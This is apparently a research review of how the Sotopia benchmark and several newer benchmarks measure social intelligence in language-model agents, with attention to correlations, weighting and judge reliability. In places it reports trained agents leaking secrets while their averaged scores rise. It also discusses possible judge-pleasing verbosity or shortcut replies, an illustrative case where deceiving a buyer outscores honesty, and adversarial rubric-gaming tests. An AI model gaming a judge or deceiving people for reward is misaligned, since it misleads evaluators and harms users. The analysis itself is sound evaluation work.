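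Unreliable scores can make two closely related qualities look almost unrelated. Suppose the true correlation between relationship quality (REL) and respect for social rules (SOC) is 0.80. If the REL scores have a reliability of 0.60 and the SOC scores 0.20, the observed correlation will be 0.80 × √(0.60 × 0.20), or about 0.28.

Low reliability could easily hide overlap between believability (BEL) and relationship (REL) in the 2023 human ratings. A rough estimate from kappa puts the reliability of the averaged ratings at about 0.33 for BEL and 0.28 for REL. With reliabilities that low, the observed correlation would be only about 0.30 even if the two dimensions measured exactly the same thing. The true limit may be higher, but a low correlation in this data would still be weak evidence that the dimensions are distinct.

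The errors are often related, however, especially when one rater gives both scores. In that case the formula needs a second part:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y) + correlation of the errors × √((1 − reliability of X) × (1 − reliability of Y))

Suppose two scores each have a reliability of 0.50, their true correlation is 0.20, and their errors correlate at 0.60. The observed correlation is then 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40. The 0.10 is the true correlation halved by random noise, and the 0.30 comes from the rater's general impression. A moderate observed correlation can therefore reflect very different true correlations, and correcting it for unreliability alone could make it even more misleading.

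When most scores on one dimension are nearly the same, its correlation with another dimension can be weak even if the two are related and raters make no mistakes. Suppose every broken rule lowers an agent's relationship score by three points, and relationship scores otherwise have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The correlation between breaking a rule and having a lower relationship score then depends on how often agents break rules, and it is weak if they rarely do.

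| Episodes with a broken rule | Size of the correlation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 5% | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.20 |

We would expect a low correlation between social-rules (SOC) and relationship (REL) scores even if broken rules badly damaged relationships, because nearly all SOC averages are close to zero. When violations are rare, most of the differences in REL scores have other causes, so the correlation shrinks even if each violation does just as much damage. Researchers could learn more by comparing REL scores in episodes with and without a violation.

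Desai and colleagues excluded benchmarks with crowded scores, which they defined as a normalised gap of less than 0.05 between the best model and the median model. Among the ten Sotopia-RL agents, this gap, as a share of each scale's ten-point range, is 0.11 for REL but only 0.002 for BEL and 0.005 for SOC. Researchers applying the same rule would exclude BEL and SOC before testing whether they are distinct.

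### A study that applied the matrix to simulated characters

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) give an example of a multitrait-multimethod test in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*. They had language models play personas and measured six personality traits, including assertiveness, respectfulness and creative imagination. Some personas were well-known people or fictional characters. Others came from ordinary users' conversations with chatbots, so the researchers had no independent description of those users' personalities.

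The researchers measured each trait in three ways. The persona filled in an 18-item questionnaire about itself five times, with the questions in a different order each time. It also chose what it would do in 30 situations, where every option had a fixed score, and wrote answers to 18 open questions, which another language model scored. Because the situations were scored without that model, the researchers could check whether its scoring was responsible for the agreement.

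The questionnaire scores correlated well with the other two measures of the same trait, averaging 0.69 to 0.80 with the choices and 0.59 to 0.71 with the written answers, depending on the dataset. These correlations are higher than those between human and GPT-4 scores for BEL, REL and SOC, though they compare a model with itself.

Zhang and colleagues then applied Campbell and Fiske's criteria, checking whether measures of the same trait agreed more than measures of different traits. Same-trait measures agreed more in 68% of comparisons for the 75 well-known characters, and in 75% and 63% for two sets of 100 chatbot conversations. If the trait labels made no difference, this would happen in about half of comparisons. The six traits were therefore partly distinct, but 25% to 37% of comparisons failed despite the high correlations for individual traits.

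The same model produced the questionnaire answers, the choices and the written answers, so some of the agreement could come from that model's usual style. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the matrix can't separate this style from the persona's own traits. But they found that a persona's behaviour matched its own questionnaire better than other personas' questionnaires, so the model's style is less likely to explain all of the agreement.

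The same test on Sotopia's three dimensions would involve 24 comparisons, eight for each same-dimension correlation. In the 2023 data, SOC would fail at least one of them if its correlation with BEL or REL exceeded 0.33 within the human ratings, within GPT-4's scores or between the two.

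## What does a high overall score show, and what can it hide?

Whether or not the seven scores are distinct, most papers combine them into an overall score and rank agents by it. As Zhou and colleagues defined it, the overall score is a plain average:

overall = (GOAL + BEL + KNO + REL + FIN + SEC + SOC) / 7

On the original scales, the lowest possible total is 0 + 0 + 0 − 5 − 5 − 10 − 10 = −30, and the highest is 10 + 10 + 10 + 5 + 5 + 0 + 0 = 40. The overall score is the total divided by seven, so it ranges from about −4.3 to 5.7.

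Several later papers give the overall score's range as −25/7 to 45/7 (about −3.6 to 6.4). Two of them list financial benefits as running from 0 to 10, which would produce exactly those limits. In Sotopia-RL, at least, Yu and colleagues still used the original scale. They told their human raters to score financial benefits from −5 to 5, and their worked example gives Donovan −1 for offering to buy his friend a tea. Their published averages also equal the sum of the seven scores divided by seven. Adding five points to financial benefits to move it to a 0-to-10 scale would have raised their best agent's overall score on Sotopia-hard from 3.80 to 4.51.

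The range matters when someone reads a score as a percentage. A score of 3.80 is 81% of the way up the original range but 74% of the way up the other. Neither percentage means much, because an agent can reach a point 56% of the way up the original range without achieving anything. If it gets the usual 9 for believability and 0 for everything else, its overall score is 1.29.

### Two ways to understand an average

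An average of several scores can make sense for two quite different reasons. One is that a single underlying ability causes all the scores. A swimmer's times over 50, 100 and 200 metres all reflect how good a swimmer she is, so averaging them gives a steadier estimate than any one race. In symbols, each score would be

score = constant + loading × ability + error

where the loading is how strongly that score depends on the ability. Psychometricians call this a reflective model. It requires the scores to correlate with one another, because they share a cause. Scores with higher loadings and less error should get more weight. Leaving one score out should make the average less reliable without changing what it measures.

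The other reason is that the parts define the whole, as they do in a cost-of-living index. Rent and bread both belong in the index because people pay for both, whether or not their prices rise together. In this kind of model, called a formative model, the parts can be uncorrelated or even negatively correlated. But the weights need a justification from outside the data, such as how much households spend on each item, and leaving out rent would change what the index measures.

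Sotopia's overall score fits the second model better. If one social ability caused all seven scores, better agents should also keep secrets better. But in the 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues, the weakest model, MPT-30b-chat, had the best secrecy score (−0.07), and GPT-4 tied for the worst (−0.14). Those differences are tiny, but Yu and colleagues report a larger one. On the full set of tasks, their main agent scored higher on goal completion than the imitation-trained agent it started from (8.57 versus 7.80) but lower on secrecy (−0.61 versus −0.09).

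If the overall score is an index, its weights need to be justified. With equal weights, a three-point gain for learning new information cancels a three-point deduction for leaking a moderately important secret. That might be reasonable for a guest at a party, but few people would accept it for a doctor's receptionist. Yu and colleagues suggest that a training reward could emphasise relationships in therapeutic dialogue and knowledge in tutoring, which implies that the right weights depend on the job.

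### Equal weights do not give equal influence

If a teacher gives equal weight to a maths test with scores from 20 to 95 and a spelling test with scores from 89 to 91, who comes top depends almost entirely on the maths scores.

We can calculate a score's influence on a ranking by dividing its covariance with the total by the variance of the total. The shares for all the scores add up to 100%. The table applies this calculation to the average scores of the ten agents that Yu and colleagues compared on Sotopia-hard. Each dimension has a nominal weight of 14%.

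| Dimension | Lowest to highest average | Share of the variance in the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| KNO | 3.37 to 6.06 | 39% |
| GOAL | 5.61 to 7.81 | 26% |
| REL | 1.82 to 3.61 | 26% |
| FIN | 0.31 to 1.16 | 9% |
| BEL | 8.81 to 9.01 | 2% |
| SOC | −0.19 to −0.01 | Less than 1% |
| SEC | −0.26 to 0 | −2% |

Knowledge, goal completion and relationship account for about 91% of the differences in overall score between these agents. Believability and social rules barely affect the ranking, even though they make up two-sevenths of the formula. Secrecy has a small negative share because the agent with the highest overall score also leaked the most.

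The shares would differ for another group of agents. Yu and colleagues trained two of the ten agents partly or wholly to raise their knowledge scores, which widened the spread on that dimension. But believability and social-rules scores cluster near the maximum in other comparisons too, and a score that hardly varies can't affect a ranking much.

Researchers could equalise each dimension's influence on the overall score by dividing its scores by their standard deviation before averaging. This would create a worse problem here, because the tiny and possibly random differences in social-rules scores would count as much as the differences in goal completion.

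### Where Sotopia-RL's improvement came from

Yu and colleagues' main agent scored 3.80 overall on Sotopia-hard, compared with 3.16 for the imitation-trained agent. The overall score is the average of the seven dimension scores, so each dimension's share of the 0.64 gain can be calculated exactly.

| Dimension | Imitation-trained | Sotopia-RL | Change | Share of the overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
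| KNO | 3.37 | 5.53 | 2.16 | 48% |
| GOAL | 6.76 | 7.81 | 1.05 | 23% |
| REL | 2.49 | 3.41 | 0.92 | 21% |
| FIN | 0.56 | 1.16 | 0.60 | 13% |
| BEL | 9.01 | 9.01 | 0 | 0% |
| SOC | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0 | 0% |
| SEC | 0 | −0.26 | −0.26 | −6% |

The agent's overall social-intelligence score rose from 3.16 to 3.80, but the main change was in knowledge, the judge's rating of how much the agent had learned, which accounted for almost half of the gain. Someone who sees only the overall score will probably assume that the agent became more tactful or persuasive.

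Knowledge is also one of the dimensions on which GPT-4 has agreed least with human raters. In 2023, its knowledge scores for model-played characters correlated with theirs at only 0.33, compared with 0.71 for goal completion. GPT-4o may judge knowledge better, but Yu and colleagues didn't test this, because their human raters scored only goal completion.

The meaning of the knowledge score may have drifted. The rubric defines it by the new and important information the agent has gained. In a camping episode that Yu and colleagues use as a case study, their agent says it can stay close to the fire to keep warm. They count this toward knowledge because the agent is drawing on outside information, but the agent already knew that fires are warm. If the judge gives credit for offering information as well as acquiring it, an agent can raise its knowledge score by saying more.

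The trained agent certainly said more. Its utterances were about twice as long as the imitation-trained agent's and its conversations had more turns, which makes roughly 2.8 times as much text per conversation. Across the four agents for which Yu and colleagues report lengths, the overall score was higher for the wordier ones:

| Agent | Words per utterance | Turns | Overall score on Sotopia-hard |
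|---|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π | 35.5 | 10.8 | 3.20 |
| Imitation-trained | 37.2 | 14.4 | 3.16 |
| Goal-only reward | 51.8 | 19.4 | 3.49 |
| Sotopia-RL | 76.5 | 19.6 | 3.80 |

We can't tell from four agents whether longer utterances caused the higher scores, since better training might produce both. Yu and colleagues regard the longer utterances as a good sign, because social agents sometimes start giving short, formulaic replies during training.

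An experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, comes closer to isolating the effect of length. They trained agents to choose how deeply to reason before each reply, with a reward that penalised long answers. They had noticed early on that without such a penalty the model wrote longer answers but its strategy did not really improve. When they removed the penalty, the agent's output per turn, including its private reasoning, grew from 647 to 1,617 tokens (short pieces of text).

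On Sotopia-hard, goal completion then fell from 7.85 to 7.56, but the overall score rose from 3.54 to 3.56. The other six dimensions must have gained about 0.4 points in total, which hid the loss. The change is small and could be noise. Still, the overall score did not show that the agent had become more long-winded and less effective.

### A gain in one place can pay for a loss in another

When Yu and colleagues doubled the weight of goal completion in the reward, the agent scored 3.60 overall on the full set of tasks, compared with 3.55 for the imitation-trained agent. A reader who saw only these two scores would conclude that the training had helped a little or not at all.

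But the agent's secrecy score had fallen from −0.09 to −1.31, and its social-rules score from −0.06 to −0.28. The agent had also learned more from its partner, which raised its knowledge score by 1.18 points. In the overall score, that gain almost exactly offset the 1.22 points it lost by leaking secrets.

No conversation can lose more than ten points for leaking, so an average of −1.31 means at least 13% of conversations included a deduction. The full set has 90 scenarios with two pairs of characters each. If each conversation counted once, at least 24 of the 180 had a deduction, and more if most of the leaks were minor. The imitation-trained agent's average could have come from as few as two conversations.

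All four agents that Yu and colleagues rewarded only for goals, knowledge and relationships scored between −0.61 and −1.31 on secrecy across the full set. None of the agents rewarded for a single dimension scored below −0.12. Some of the disclosures may have built trust, but the overall score can't show whether a disclosure was sensible or reckless.

### The average can shrink an important difference

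In 2023, people did significantly better than GPT-4 at achieving their goals on Sotopia-hard. Zhou and colleagues report the seven scores separately, so readers have to calculate the overall scores from them.

| Player and partner | GOAL | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a person | 4.85 | 2.59 |
| Person with GPT-4 | 5.95 | 2.68 |
| Person with a person | 6.15 | 2.72 |

People talking to each other scored 1.30 points higher than GPT-4 on goal completion, but only 0.14 points higher overall. The overall score is the average of seven dimensions, so the goal-completion difference adds only 0.19 to it, and small differences in GPT-4's favour on believability, knowledge, social rules and financial benefits offset some of that. A reader who saw only the overall score might conclude that GPT-4 was about as socially able as people.

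Comparisons with newer agents lead to odd conclusions, as they did for the relationship score. The version of GPT-4 that scored these people in 2023 later gave the imitation-trained Qwen2.5-7B an overall score of 3.32 on Sotopia-hard. That is well above the people's score, although the model had different partners and probably some different tasks.

### One partner can reverse the ranking

Yu and colleagues tested three agents with five different partners, always with GPT-4o as judge. The table gives their overall scores on Sotopia-hard.

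| Partner | Imitation-trained | Goal-only reward | Sotopia-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained Qwen2.5-7B | 3.16 | 3.49 | 3.79 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.20 | 3.45 | 3.74 |
| GPT-4o | 3.04 | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.35 | 3.43 | 3.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.97 | 2.95 | 3.13 |

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as partner, the Sotopia-RL agent had the lowest overall score of the three, below the agent it started from. Its goal completion was slightly higher than that agent's (6.71 compared with 6.54), so it must have lost about 0.9 points on the other six dimensions combined. Yu and colleagues don't report which ones. It may have harmed its relationship with Claude, revealed more secrets or learned less, and each problem would need a different fix.

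The Sotopia-RL agent's score varied by 0.66 points depending on its partner, about as much as training improved its score with the usual partner. Averaged over the five partners, training raised the score by 0.37 points, a little under 60% of that gain. This suggests that much of what the agent learned carried over to unfamiliar partners, but an overall score measured with a single partner describes the pair as much as the agent.

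Even the same pair of models doesn't always get the same score. Yu and colleagues report that the Sotopia-RL agent, with GPT-4o as its partner on Sotopia-hard, scored 3.61 in their main comparison and 3.69 in their test with different partners. They don't explain the difference, which may come from separate runs or different pairs of characters.

### Recent overall scores are close together

Wang, Li and colleagues, who developed the AMPO method, published overall scores for a wider range of models, with GPT-4o as both partner and judge. The Sotopia-RL figures come from Yu and colleagues' main comparison, which used the same partner and judge.

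| Agent | All tasks | Sotopia-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B with AMPO | 3.98 | 3.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with AMPO | 3.94 | 3.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with Sotopia-RL | 3.90 | 3.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.77 | 3.30 |
| GPT-4o | 3.76 | 3.46 |
| OpenAI o1 | 3.69 | 3.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no social training | 3.62 | 3.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.59 | 3.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.49 | 2.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no social training | 3.13 | 2.90 |

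For comparison, GPT-4's scores in the 2023 study average 3.31 across all tasks. The models in this table date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do.

The two papers also share some data. Their scores for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 are identical to two decimal places, so the second set doesn't confirm the first.

Apart from the untrained Qwen model, all the agents in the table score within half a point of one another on the full set, on a scale ten points wide. The top three are within 0.08 of one another, and Yu and colleagues' two results for one agent differ by that same amount, so the order of the top three means very little.

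An untrained Llama-3.1-8B also scored above Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger and generally more capable model. Wang, Li and colleagues think that reasoning models lose track of social goals and repeat themselves. They may be right, since they examined the reasoning itself. Alternatively, GPT-4o may give higher scores to a style of reply that models trained to reason about mathematics and code don't use.

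More recent papers tend to emphasize goal completion. Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026) report that their Qwen2.5-7B agent beat GPT-4o by 7.32% on average goal completion. If GPT-4o's average was 7.58, as the earlier papers imply, that is a gain of about 0.55 points. If the other dimensions didn't change, this gain would raise the overall score by only 0.08.

### What can we infer from a high score?

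When two agents have the same tasks, partners and judge, a higher overall score shows only that the judge rated one agent's outcomes higher in total, by the judge's own standards and with the chosen weights. If the gap is large and appears with several partners, the higher-scoring agent probably handles these role-plays better.

Some evidence suggests that such gains aren't confined to Sotopia. Wang, Li and colleagues tested their agents, without further training, on bargaining games from NegotiationArena, a benchmark scored by profit rather than a judge's opinion. In a buying and selling game with GPT-4o, the Qwen agent's average profit rose from 11.90 to 17.94 after training, and its win rate rose from 38.1% to 54.6%. The players' combined profit also rose, from 13.87 to 23.96, so the agent wasn't simply taking more from its partner. This is good evidence that the training improved bargaining,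 but the games didn't test other social skills, such as comforting a friend or keeping a secret.

The overall score is much weaker evidence of honesty. Suppose the woman with the failing gearbox can disclose the fault and sell for $2,200, or hide it and get the full $3,000. A judge might score her two choices like this.

| Dimension | Discloses the fault | Hides the fault |
|---|---|---|
| BEL | 9 | 9 |
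| REL | 1 | 2 |
| KNO | 2 | 2 |
| FIN | 1 | 3 |
| GOAL | 5 | 10 |
| SEC | 0 | 0 |
| SOC | 0 | −4 |
| Overall | 2.57 | 3.14 |

Hiding the fault earns the higher overall score even though the judge notices the lie and deducts substantially for it. Honesty would score higher only if the judge deducted more than eight points on social rules for the lie. If the judge also treated the gearbox as a secret and deducted points for revealing it, honesty would score even lower. These scores are illustrative, but Li and colleagues' averaged reward allows the same trade-off.

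We also can't learn much about safety from the overall score. The Sotopia-RL agent did no worse than the imitation-trained agent on tests of toxic language and moral judgement. But when prompted to abandon its usual restraint, it answered only 40% of the moral questions correctly, compared with 39% for the imitation-trained agent. A buyer therefore can't take a high score as a sign that an agent will resist manipulation.

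The recent scores all come from conversations between models, so they don't show whether an agent would succeed with real people. Yu and colleagues list testing with people as future work. Wang, Li and colleagues had three annotators compare conversations on goal completion, relationship and financial benefits. The annotators preferred the AMPO agents, but didn't rate knowledge, secrecy, social rules or believability. They also read the conversations rather than taking part in them, and a reader may find a 77-word reply considerate even if someone who received ten in a row might want to leave.

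Wang, Chong and colleagues ask whether agents in this whole line of work are learning human-like social inference or just finding "shortcut utterances" that maximise success. An average of seven scores can't show which, since a shortcut that satisfies the judge will raise it as much as a real skill would.

### Averages, profiles and minimum standards

There is still a good case for publishing an overall score, because it can reveal declines on other dimensions that the goal-completion score misses. In one experiment, Wang, Li and colleagues compared an agent that replied immediately with one that first analysed its partner's intentions and its own speaking style. On Sotopia-hard, the second agent scored higher on goal completion (7.28 compared with 7.08) but much lower overall (2.80 compared with 3.40), so its scores on the other six dimensions must have been 4.4 points lower in total.

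A fixed average also makes it harder to pick favourable results. With seven scores, a research team can nearly always find one on which its agent comes first. Researchers who train an agent by reinforcement learning also have to combine the scores somehow, because the method requires a single reward.

The simplest improvement is to publish the seven scores next to the average, as Yu and colleagues do in their appendix. Readers can then apply their own weights. A language school might care mostly about relationship and knowledge, while a bank would look at secrecy first. However, seven separate scores don't show which agent is better overall, and readers in a hurry will probably go back to the average.

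Minimum standards deal with compensation more directly. Researchers would first reject any agent that scored below a set level on secrecy or social rules, then rank the rest by overall score. The table applies this rule to eight of Yu and colleagues' agents on the full set of tasks, using an illustrative minimum average of −0.10 on each of the two dimensions.

| Reward | Overall | SEC | SOC | Meets the standard? |
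|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, knowledge and relationships equally | 3.94 | −0.61 | −0.08 | No |
| Relationships only | 3.91 | −0.03 | −0.05 | Yes |
| All three, relationships doubled | 3.90 | −0.74 | −0.09 | No |
| Knowledge only | 3.82 | −0.03 | −0.03 | Yes |
| Goals only | 3.80 | −0.06 | −0.06 | Yes |
| All three, knowledge doubled | 3.76 | −1.18 | −0.33 | No |
| All three, goals doubled | 3.60 | −1.31 | −0.28 | No |
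| None (imitation only) | 3.55 | −0.09 | −0.06 | Yes |

The agent rewarded only for relationships ranks second on overall score, just 0.03 behind the winner. Its average deduction for leaking secrets is about a twentieth of the winner's, so most people choosing an agent to handle private information would presumably prefer it.

The −0.10 cut-off is arbitrary. The imitation-trained agent passes on secrecy by only 0.01, so one more small leak could have made it fail. An agent could also leak a critical secret once in 180 conversations and still pass comfortably.

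A limit on the number of serious leaks and violations would be better, but the test would have to be much larger than Sotopia's usual one. An agent with no serious violations in 180 independent conversations could still have a true rate as high as about 1.7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a service that holds 10,000 conversations a day, that rate would mean about 170 serious violations daily.

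## Do other benchmark designs separate social abilities better?

Publishing the seven Sotopia-Eval scores beside their average helps only if the scores measure different things. Several newer benchmarks try to ensure this, some by asking a separate question about each ability and others by keeping Sotopia's conversations but measuring something its rubric doesn't cover.

### SocialEval: reaching a goal and recognising a skill

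Sotopia's goal score measures whether William kept the blanket, but not which abilities he used. *SOCIALEVAL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) scores goals and abilities separately. Hired screenwriters wrote its 153 branching stories, in which the tested model plays the main character.

One story is about a student who wants to escape bullying. It begins with a confrontation, and he can then take the problem to his teacher. At each turning point, the model chooses from a short list of replies, usually two, such as giving the teacher a calm account of what happened or demanding that she expel the bully. Each choice leads to a different scene, and eventually to an ending that the writers marked as a success or a failure. The stories average 9.5 possible paths and 1.4 successful endings.

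The questions in the ability test are about the replies themselves. For the calm account, a question might be which of several replies shows persuasive skill, with plausible wrong answers. The 2,493 questions cover 32 abilities from a psychological inventory, including persuasion and anger management. Some of the others, such as time management, are not obviously social.

The writers fixed the correct answers in advance, so neither test needs a judge. A judge's general impression or leniency therefore can't affect the scores.

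DeepSeek-R1 had the highest model scores on both tests in the Chinese version.

| Measure | People, average | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability questions answered correctly | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| Goals reached, all stories | 61.8% | 47.1% |
| Goals reached, cooperation stories | 60.0% | 57.8% |
| Goals reached, competition stories | 55.0% | 32.2% |
| Goals reached, induction stories | 65.0% | 26.9% |

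DeepSeek-R1 recognised the abilities almost as well as people did but reached its goals much less often. The gap was widest in the "induction" stories, where the character has to get someone to act against their own interests. The human figures for single story types are rough because they come from 20 graduate students who each played 14 stories.

Chen and colleagues also compared the choices in stories where people succeeded and models failed. The models tended to prefer positive replies even when these led to failure. They may have been too inflexible to recognise that friendliness wasn't working, or their training may have made them less likely to manipulate anyone. Few people would say a model lacks social intelligence because it fails at its goal by refusing to trick a neighbour out of her savings.

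SocialEval is less successful at separating abilities among models. Across the 19 models in the main results, the Chinese goal and ability scores correlate at 0.95. Scores for two of the five ability groups, social engagement and cooperation, also correlate at 0.95. The models range from small open ones to OpenAI's o1, so differences in general capability probably explain much of the correlation. Even so, the scores don't show that the 32 ability labels refer to 32 different abilities.

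Chen and colleagues found that the internal representations of questions and correct replies formed clearer clusters for the five groups of abilities in Llama-3.1-70B than in the 8B version. This is some evidence that the groups are distinct, but the questions follow the definitions of the abilities, so the clusters could partly reflect the questions' wording.

Fixed replies also limit what a model can do. When five models wrote their own replies, annotators found a close match among the options for 67% of the Chinese replies and 60% of the English ones. The story doesn't allow for the rest. Each story also takes about 12 hours to write and costs about $40.

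### NICE: a theory and expert review

In *NICE*, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent overlap before writing any questions. They began with a theory of how people notice social cues, interpret them and choose a response. They combined it with other theories of social intelligence and interviews with ten experts to draft a list of abilities.

Sixteen experts then rated whether each ability was necessary, relevant and distinguishable from the others. Where they still disagreed, a group of five experts discussed the definitions and voted on changes, including merging abilities that overlapped heavily. The final framework has 11 dimensions, such as communication and social responsibility, divided into 34 narrower abilities.

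To set the weights, nine experts compared the components in pairs. Qi and colleagues measured how consistent each expert's comparisons were, and used only the seven experts who passed a threshold. For example, an expert who considers communication twice as important as imitation, and imitation three times as important as moral judgement, should consider communication six times as important as moral judgement. Understanding other people got a weight of 22%, and moral and ethical intelligence got 3%.

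The weights are based on expert opinions rather than test results, although Qi and colleagues call them empirically calibrated. They still have a stated basis, which Sotopia's equal weights lack. They made little difference, since the five tested models ranked in the same order with and without them.

The benchmark has 137 questions, each written for one narrow ability and reviewed by 12 people who had not helped write them. A model ranks three possible responses from best to worst and gets credit only if the whole order is right, so guessing succeeds one time in six.

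Ranking all the responses can reveal errors that picking only the best one would hide. In a question about a first meeting, one option is to bow at 180 degrees. The models and the people all identified the best response, and 71% of the people ranked the bow last. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never ranked it last, and GPT-5.5's explanation described the bow as polite. Sotopia's single believability score can't show this kind of error.

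The models averaged higher than a group of 14 people across all questions (75.1% to 70.4%) but lower on communication (42.8% to 51.8%). The two models with the best overall scores had the worst communication scores, while Claude Opus 4.7 came first on communication and last overall. Qi and colleagues take this as a sign that communication is a relatively independent skill.

The evidence for this is weak. Communication has only 12 questions, and the best and worst models differ by less than two questions. Running the test three times adds little information, because the models usually gave the same answer each time. Some of the questions may also be ambiguous, since Communication was the hardest dimension for people and the reviewers gave its questions the lowest average rating for clarity and a stable order of answers.

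Qi and colleagues don't report correlations between the 11 dimension scores or a factor analysis. With five models and 14 people, such an analysis would have been very unreliable. The expert review is good evidence that the definitions are distinct, but the scores could still rise and fall together. NICE also involves no interaction, so even on questions about long conversations, test-takers only rank prepared replies. The questions are set in Chinese contexts, and some of the norms may not apply elsewhere.

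### SI-Bench: real conversations and separate scores for understanding

None of Sotopia's seven dimensions directly scores whether an agent understood its partner. *SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) scores understanding separately from the reply, using 2,221 conversations between real users of a Chinese social networking app. Each conversation ends with a difficult message, such as a sarcastic remark, a vague answer or a question that tests the other person's commitment.

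The model has to explain the sender's motive, its cause and the emotion behind it, then state an intention and a strategy for replying, and write a reply. Three annotators scored these parts at 0, 5 or 10 for 312 of the conversations. Their agreement was fairly good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.712, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Writer | Understanding the motive | Quality of a direct reply |
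|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.68 | 6.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.04 | 5.94 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 7.62 | 5.28 |
| GPT-4o | 5.63 | 4.54 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro Character | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro explained motives much better than the human expert but wrote slightly worse replies. Doubao 1.5 Pro Character, a ByteDance model, explained motives very poorly, yet its replies scored higher than GPT-4o's. Across the eight models, scores for explaining motives and for replying correlate at 0.57, well below the 0.95 in SocialEval. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but this is some of the better evidence that understanding someone and replying well can be separate abilities.

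Writing an analysis before replying didn't help much. For all eight models, annotators in blind comparisons preferred the direct reply to the one written after an analysis. The human expert's replies also scored slightly lower after an analysis, falling from 6.40 to 6.13. In one example, the analysis recommended changing the subject, and the model followed that advice too literally.

The human baseline is one graduate student, who wrote much shorter explanations than the models did. The rubric gives full marks for deep insight, and longer explanations have more room for it. The gap in understanding scores may therefore reflect writing effort as much as ability.

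The reply score also has a familiar flaw, because it combines language, strategy and the effect on the relationship. A reply must actively guide the conversation to get a 10. A warm reply that lets the other person lead would probably get a 5, which many people would think unfair. Real messages make the benchmark more realistic than Sotopia's invented scenes, but the conversation stops after one reply, so no one finds out how the real recipient would have reacted.

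### New measures for Sotopia's conversations

To score conversations with vague, culturally mismatched or emotional partners, Xuan and colleagues added two five-point scales to Sotopia's, one for mutual understanding and one for how much confusion remained at the end.

The mutual understanding score detects problems that the believability (BEL) score largely misses. When GPT-4o-mini talked to a vague partner, its believability score fell from 8.78 to 7.58, a drop equal to 12% of the scale. The mutual understanding score fell from 4.56 to 1.76, a drop equal to 70% of its scale.

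The benchmark also shows that such failures are hard to repair. Xuan and colleagues told agents to ask clarifying questions and paraphrase what they heard, but Qwen2.5-7B's mutual understanding score with a vague partner barely changed (from 1.91 to 1.90). Training on successful conversations raised the score to 2.15, still far below the 4.45 the model achieved with a normal partner.

On 120 episodes, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.79 for mutual understanding and 0.80 for remaining confusion, much higher than the correlations for believability and relationship in the 2023 Sotopia study. But the sample mixed normal partners with very difficult ones, and almost any rater can tell a clear conversation from a very confused one. The correlations would probably be lower among episodes with the same kind of partner.

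The two new scales also seem to measure nearly the same thing. Their averages correlate at 0.98 across the 16 combinations of model and partner, so one scale would probably have been enough. This overlap is unsurprising, since people who understand each other are rarely confused. The design also loses some realism because the difficult partners follow instructions that exaggerate one habit, such as being vague, and real people are seldom vague in every sentence.

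In *SOTOPIA-Ω*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) added two measures of what they call social instruction following, one for how varied an agent's turns are and one for how relevant they are to its goal. They had noticed that agents sometimes reached their goals while repeating themselves or drifting off the subject.

The diversity measure scores the similarity of each pair of an agent's turns, then raises that score to the tenth power so that only near-repeats matter. A similarity of 0.5 becomes about 0.001, while 0.99 becomes 0.90. For relevance, GPT-4 rates each turn, and a formula converts the average rating to a fixed scale.

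The table shows results for agents talking to copies of themselves. The trained versions learned from conversations in which a larger model followed advice from negotiation theory.

| Agent | Goal completion | Diversity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.60 | 91.5 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 8.12 | 69.1 | 63.0 |
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 4.27 | 17.3 | 55.7 |
| Mistral-7B, trained | 8.73 | 79.7 | 64.6 |
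| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 8.91 | 81.9 | 64.2 |

Untrained Llama-3-8B came within half a point of GPT-4 on goal completion but repeated itself much more. The trained Mistral and Qwen agents scored higher than GPT-4 on goal completion but were also more repetitive than GPT-4. Diversity therefore adds information that the goal score lacks, and it doesn't depend on a judge's rating of the whole conversation. Relevance is less informative because it barely differs among the four stronger agents and relies on GPT-4's rating of each turn.

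Neither measure captures social skill directly. Someone who refuses a pushy salesman three times in the same words is repetitive but may be handling him well. Friends wander off the subject, and an agent that never did might seem cold. The diversity measure compares an agent's utterances only with one another, so it would miss GPT-4's habit of rephrasing what its partner said.

### Repairing the rubric

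Rewriting a rubric takes much less work than building a new benchmark, but a longer rubric isn't always better. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 more detailed score descriptions in 2023, its agreement with human scores for social rules turned negative.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) presents a more systematic way to test and repair rubrics for model judges. First, three language models vote on whether each criterion covers a single behaviour, avoids contradicting itself and can be judged from the available text. They also check whether its high and low scores are defined concretely and whether it is clear when the criterion applies.

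Roy and colleagues then test whether different judges using the rubric agree, whether the scores predict which of two responses people prefer, and whether a criterion fits the kind of prompt it came from better than it fits unrelated prompts. Finally, one model tries to write responses that score well while violating the purpose of a criterion, and another model checks whether it succeeded.

They applied these tests to rubrics from six methods, including their own, using general chatbot responses rather than social role-play. No method did best on every test. Their own best-written rubrics passed an average of 4.45 of the five writing checks, but rubrics from other methods had higher agreement between judges or better predicted human preferences. The method with the highest agreement was not the hardest to fool. A rubric can therefore be clear and consistent without measuring what people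 care about.

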